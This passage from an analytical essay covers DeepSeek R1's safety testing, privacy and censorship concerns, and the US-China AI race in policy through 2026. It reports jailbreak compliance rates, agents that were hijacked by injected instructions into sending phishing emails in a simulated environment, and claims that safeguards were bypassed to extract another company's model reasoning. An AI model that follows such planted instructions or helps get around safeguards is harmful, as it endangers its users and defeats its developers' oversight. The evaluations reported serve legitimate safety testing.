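R1 and V3 started from the same pretrained model, so something in R1's later training probably made it less safe, though these figures can't show which step did it.

The filter matters even more. On DeepSeek's own service, a list of keywords flags suspicious conversations. V3 then checks each flagged answer against eleven standards, and the system withdraws any answer that fails. With the filter, R1 gave about as few unsafe answers as o1. But the filter is not part of the weights, so people who download R1 get the version in the first row unless they build a filter themselves. DeepSeek recommended that other companies offering R1 build one.

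On HarmBench, where a higher score is safer, R1 scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributed the low score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which pose little threat to public safety. The unfiltered score rose to 58.0% when the chain of thought was hidden, so R1's reasoning often contained material that its final answer left out. This was a drawback of the visible reasoning that users liked.

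Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about bioweapons that people can't easily find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model was about the worst Anthropic had ever tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not say which version Anthropic had tested or how many questions it had asked. He also said he didn't think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", but that they might be later in 2025 or in 2026.

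In September 2025 CAISI, a US government centre, evaluated R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, but when CAISI used a common jailbreak, it still responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Several American models had done far worse than 8% in Cisco's test. The two tests used different requests and attacks, but it looks as though American companies had improved their safeguards a lot in eight months and DeepSeek had not.

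CAISI also tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email on someone's behalf. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. This mainly endangers people who use DeepSeek's models.

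The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful and, according to MeriTalk, wrote that its measurements had known methodological limitations, but a gap of 94% to 8% is too large for details of method to explain.

None of these tests compared what people could do with and without R1, so none measured how much danger it added. DeepSeek conceded that better reasoning could make a dangerous plan more workable, but the evaluations don't document a real attack that depended on R1. The lack of a documented attack is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for a closed model, whose owner can search its logs for misuse. Nobody has logs of what people do with their own copies of R1, and downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% between January and CAISI's report.

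### Privacy and censorship

People on X often confused misuse of the weights with complaints that DeepSeek's app collected people's data and censored political topics. Running a private copy of R1 makes misuse harder to stop, but it keeps the user's data away from DeepSeek. When the broadcaster Liv Boeree compared the app to TikTok, someone replied that R1 could run without an internet connection. She asked how many people would do that. Probably very few would, since Mowshowitz put the cost of a suitable machine at about $6,000. Mowshowitz himself used DeepSeek's website, though he avoided the app.

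The privacy concern had some basis. *DeepSeek Security Vulnerabilities Roundup*, by the security company Network Intelligence, describes a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password. It held over a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text. The exposure came from poor security on DeepSeek's servers, so it did not affect chats with copies of R1 that people ran themselves.

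Censorship may be partly in the weights. Mowshowitz wrote that self-hosted R1 gave balanced answers on subjects the Chinese Communist Party dislikes, and that the censorship came from monitoring on DeepSeek's website. The website did add a layer of censorship, since one of its filter's eleven standards is compliance with local laws and policies. But CAISI found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading party narratives four times as often as American models did. In a later CAISI test with more questions, R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when answering in Chinese. In 2026 CAISI ran V4 itself instead of using DeepSeek's service. If it tested the earlier models the same way, a private copy avoids some but not all of the censorship.

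### DeepSeek's newer models

V4 is much more capable than R1, so its safeguards matter more. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation measured V4's abilities but not how often it complies with harmful requests. CAISI estimated that V4 would solve 32% of 285 difficult hacking challenges, the same as GPT-5.4 mini and less than half of GPT-5.5's 71%. This success rate is a better indication of real danger than a refusal rate, and it suggests that V4 gave hackers little they could not already get from American models, at least when those models' safeguards allowed it.

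CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined the safeguards of another Chinese model with open weights, using V4 for comparison. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models but many more than the American ones. CAISI graded the answers' detail, not their correctness. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. A model can therefore do well on a refusal test and still help with harmful work. CAISI added that people who host an open model can bypass its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks.

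R1 was probably safe enough to publish. Each new open model is harder to call safe, because the models keep getting more capable and people can still remove their safeguards. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had hacking skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. If open models stay that close behind, a closed model's safeguards will keep a dangerous skill out of general use for only months.

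## Did R1 make the race with China the main frame for AI in 2025?

When DeepSeek released R1, many people in Washington already judged AI policy mainly by whether it would keep the United States ahead of China. This race frame had influential supporters in the AI industry and among Congress's advisers, and the new Trump administration adopted it in its first week. R1 made the race look closer, and advocates of very different policies claimed that it supported their positions.

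### Before R1

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long series of essays called "Situational Awareness". He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, with superhuman AI soon after, and that the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. He expected the US government to take charge of the final stage and wanted AI companies to guard their models against Chinese spies. He also argued for racing on safety grounds, because a lead of two years rather than two months would give a country time to slow down when the technology became dangerous.

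The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up a similar idea that November. Its first recommendation was a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI before China. On 6 January 2025 Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued in the Wall Street Journal for tighter chip controls.

On 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI. The next day he presented Stargate, and OpenAI said the project would secure American leadership in AI. On 23 January he signed an order making American dominance in AI official policy. The order also called for an AI Action Plan, according to a notice from NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. All of this came before the selloff, and Trump's staff and the companies must have planned most of it before R1.

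### Was it a Sputnik moment?

After Sputnik, the United States founded NASA, spent more on science education and eventually raced the Soviet Union to the moon. Andreessen's comparison therefore suggested that America needed another national effort. Trump said something similar when he called R1 a wake-up call and told American industry to be "laser-focused on competing to win". But he also welcomed R1, since a cheaper way of making AI would save Americans money too.

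Sacks wrote on X that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, which had "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. Its main requirement for developers of large models was to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations and share their safety test results. Training V3 took about a thirtieth of that, so an American company could have trained the same model without reporting the run. R1 was therefore no evidence that the order had held anyone back.

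Samuel Hammond denied that R1 was a Sputnik moment. He thought DeepSeek's models were impressive but about as good as an informed observer should have expected. He also asked people to imagine American leaders responding to the real Sputnik by lifting export controls on satellite technology.

Yishan Wong, a former head of Reddit, thought people were overreacting because DeepSeek was Chinese. He wrote on X that if a university lab in the Midwest had found the same methods, everyone would have called it a great week for AI and started copying them. He preferred to compare R1 with Google around 2004, when the company described how its systems worked and others learned to build their own. Mowshowitz made a similar point, joking that it was as if the Soviets had told the world how to make Sputniks and handed out free ones after the Americans had already worked out how to build a bigger one.

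Yann LeCun also rejected the national comparison. ITPro's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has Silicon Valley flustered* reports that he wrote that people who concluded China was overtaking the United States were reading R1 wrong, and that "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones". He posted this on LinkedIn and X, and Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek's Open-Source LLM Gets High Praise in Silicon Valley* dates the X post to 25 January. DeepSeek had built on published research, including Meta's, and now everyone could build on DeepSeek's. LeCun worked for Meta, the largest American publisher of open weights, and "surpassing" was too strong for a model that at best matched o1, but he was right that secrecy had given OpenAI only a few months' lead.

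The journalist Karen Hao also thought the coverage focused too much on China, and that the bigger story was that DeepSeek had found a better way to develop AI than relentless scaling. Her objection was weaker, because V3 was one of the largest models anyone had publicly described.

Mowshowitz was more worried about the reaction to R1 than about R1 itself. He feared another "missile gap", the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had far more missiles. A government that thought it was losing might push companies to drop their safety work and rush to build AI more capable than people. He accepted that a desperate race could make sense if DeepSeek was about to build AGI and give it away, and nobody could stop it or make a deal. But he didn't think the United States was behind, and he took DeepSeek's signature on the Chinese safety commitments as a sign that agreement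 was possible. His objection weakens Aschenbrenner's argument, because a lead makes AI safer only if the country that has it is willing to give up some of it to work on safety.

### One model, opposite policies

| Policy | Who cited R1 for it | Their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls | Amodei, Hammond | DeepSeek was short of chips, and better enforcement would keep it short |
| Looser chip controls | Chamath Palihapitiya | The United States should supply the chips that run finished models, even to China |
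| Less federal regulation | Sacks | China would not restrain its own companies |
| A federal law overriding state AI laws | Dean Ball, OpenAI | State laws would slow American companies down |
| More open models | LeCun | Everyone can build on published work |
| A ban on trade in AI with China | Senator Josh Hawley | Money and data sent to Chinese AI would help China against the United States |
| More skilled immigration | Adam Ozimek, an economist | The best engineers would come to America |

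Ball warned on X that a "broader policy agenda" lay behind much of the exaggerated commentary. Later in the same thread, he called for overriding state AI laws, a policy he already favoured. Palihapitiya acknowledged a financial interest in the chips.

R1 could be cited for so many policies because people disagreed about where America's lead came from. Those who credited chips could use R1 to argue for guarding them, while those who credited talent could use it to argue for recruiting. R1 was weakest as an argument against regulation, because DeepSeek had caught up under rules that were in some ways stricter than America's. China already required companies to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment, and it censored the chatbots' answers.

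### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

A simpler explanation for R1 was that DeepSeek had stolen it. In the days after the selloff, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, which its terms of service forbid. Sacks spoke of "substantial evidence", but neither he nor OpenAI published any. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service in autumn 2024. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, argued that R1 made the same mistakes as o1, but models trained in similar ways on similar text often share mistakes.

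In a post on X, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had meanwhile congratulated DeepSeek for having "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. His comment is consistent with R1-Zero's training, which used no worked examples, and with the fact that OpenAI had kept o1's chain of thought hidden. Distillation could have helped more with V3 or with the readable examples that DeepSeek used to start training R1. In material published with its Nature paper, DeepSeek wrote that web pages used to pretrain V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not included them deliberately.

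In April 2025, OpenAI gave the House China committee a more specific account, saying that DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek probably broke OpenAI's terms, but this would not make R1 a copy of o1, and outsiders cannot tell how much the extracted reasoning helped.

The accusations have since spread to other Chinese companies. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed only about 1% of the exchanges to DeepSeek. In April the White House science office warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by groups based mainly in China (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). On 22 July the office's director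 said that Moonshot might have run a covert platform for distilling American models (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks*, 2026). The case against the Chinese industry is therefore much stronger than in January 2025, but the case about R1 still depends mostly on OpenAI's own claims.

### How officials used the race frame in 2025

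Two weeks after the selloff, Vice-President JD Vance gave the Trump administration's first major speech on AI (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He spent much of it attacking European regulation and said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned governments against cheap, subsidised technology from "authoritarian regimes", giving security cameras and 5G equipment as examples. He then repeated the old saying that if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product, which must have made many listeners think of DeepSeek's free app.

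OpenAI was much more direct. On 13 March Lehane (2025), its vice president of global affairs, sent the White House proposals for the Action Plan. He wrote that R1 was at best on par with several American models but mattered "as a gauge of the state of this competition" and showed that America's lead was narrowing. He called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" and compared it with Huawei. But Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI industry at the Carnegie Endowment, had told the Washington Post that other Chinese start-ups received more government money and that DeepSeek took the government by surprise.

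Lehane also wrote that DeepSeek's models were more likely to give instructions for crimes such as identity fraud, and attributed this to the Chinese Communist Party's attitude to American intellectual property. That attitude is a poor explanation, because Meta's Llama had done almost as badly in the Cisco test he used as evidence.

In the letter, Lehane then asked for protection from state AI laws, with 781 AI bills already before state legislatures that year. He argued that such laws would benefit China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies. He also wanted American companies to stay free to train on copyrighted works, since Chinese companies would use them anyway. This request was awkward because OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of taking its models' outputs. Lehane said the proposals came from OpenAI's Economic Blueprint or updated it. OpenAI had first published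 that document a week before R1, so DeepSeek gave it a new argument for policies it already wanted.

Anthropic also cited R1 in its submission, but focused on how readily the model gives information about biological weapons, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*.

In April the House China committee published "DeepSeek Unmasked", which accused the company of spying, stealing American technology and evading export controls. That same week Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Officials had told Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The administration had reportedly begun discussing H20 limits within days of the selloff, so R1 may well have hastened the decision, although Biden's officials had considered the idea too.

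The ban lasted three months. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licences, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. Howard Lutnick explained on CNBC that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. So the government justified both the ban and its reversal in terms of the race.

The White House published its Action Plan, "Winning the Race", on 23 July. The plan called for less regulation, faster construction of data centres, better enforcement of chip controls and more American open models. It also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, which led to the tests of DeepSeek published that September. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a 25% cut. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 by the measure used in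 the export rules. Trump justified the sales mainly by citing jobs and revenue, and he excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from the deal.

| Document or decision in 2025 | DeepSeek | China or the race |
|---|---|---|
| Vance's speech, February | No mention | Unnamed "authoritarian regimes" |
| OpenAI's submission, March | Named repeatedly | A contest between democratic and autocratic AI |
| H20 restriction, April | No mention | Chips might reach a Chinese supercomputer |
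| House China committee's report, April | Main subject | DeepSeek as a tool of the Communist Party |
| H20 reversal, July | No mention | Chinese reliance on American technology |
| AI Action Plan, July | No mention | A race for global dominance |
| H200 decision, December | No mention | Sales compatible with national security |

A competitor and a committee set up to investigate China mentioned DeepSeek in their documents, but the administration did not cite the company when it made its main decisions.

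### What would have happened without R1?

The administration would probably have talked about a race even without R1. It had revoked Biden's order, backed Stargate and commissioned the Action Plan before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. Chip policy moved back and forth over the year, and trade talks with China and lobbying by Nvidia probably explain that better than R1 does. Officials may have had DeepSeek in mind even when they left it out of a document, but the order of events makes a large effect unlikely.

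Appeals to the race with China also failed in some important debates. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, although supporters of the freeze had warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China. Trump returned to the idea in December with an executive order against state AI laws, again citing a race with adversaries, though such an order, unlike an act of Congress, cannot override state laws.

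R1 had a clearer effect on American open models. On 31 January 2025 Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since 2019, and Altman presented them as an open alternative made in the United States. Windows Central's *Meta AI lead scientist claims open source is the secret ingredient* noted that Altman had already talked in 2024 about releasing open-source projects, so R1 was probably not the only reason. That summer Nathan Lambert started a campaign for American open models because Chinese companies had taken the lead in them. Without R1, their lead would probably have taken longer to become a national concern.

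### From winning the race to depending on China

In January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote Trump's H200 decision into its rules. It would now consider applications to sell such chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Sellers could ship China no more than half the volume they sold to American customers, and a US laboratory had to test the chips first. Republicans who agreed that there was a race were divided over whether selling chips helped to win it, and the same month a House committee approved a bill that would let Congress block such sales.

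Congress was also looking at the models that American companies were getting from China. In April the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened an investigation into models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). In their joint report that November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove.

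By then American companies were using Chinese models for ordinary work. Airbnb used customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model that was part of a larger system could take six months.

These figures show wide use but are weaker evidence of dependence. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Airbnb ran its models on American servers, and the committees agreed that doing so greatly reduced the risk of sending data to China. China cannot take those models back, but it could withhold future ones. The House Homeland Security Committee cited reports that Beijing had considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. The chairmen also pointed out that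 developers can adapt and rename a model until nobody knows where it came from, so it is harder to find than a radio on a tower.

The chairmen gave more attention to Zhipu than to DeepSeek, which was no longer the main worry. An American developer had judged Zhipu's latest open model comparable at building cyberattacks to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been released in restricted form five months earlier. DeepSeek came up in connection with South Korea, where an attacker had breached several large banks and other financial institutions in September and October. Public reports said the attacker had used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

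*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) listed some of the report's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and starting an American open-weight initiative. The House Select Committee on China announced the report in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), using the word "addicted" for China's strategy as Lutnick had for America's.

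LeCun had offered open source as an alternative to thinking about a race, but the chairmen now wanted American open models to win one. Such models would let companies like Airbnb stop relying on Alibaba. But people could strip their safeguards, as they could with Zhipu's model, where the House Homeland Security Committee expected the computing needed to do so to cost only a few thousand dollars.
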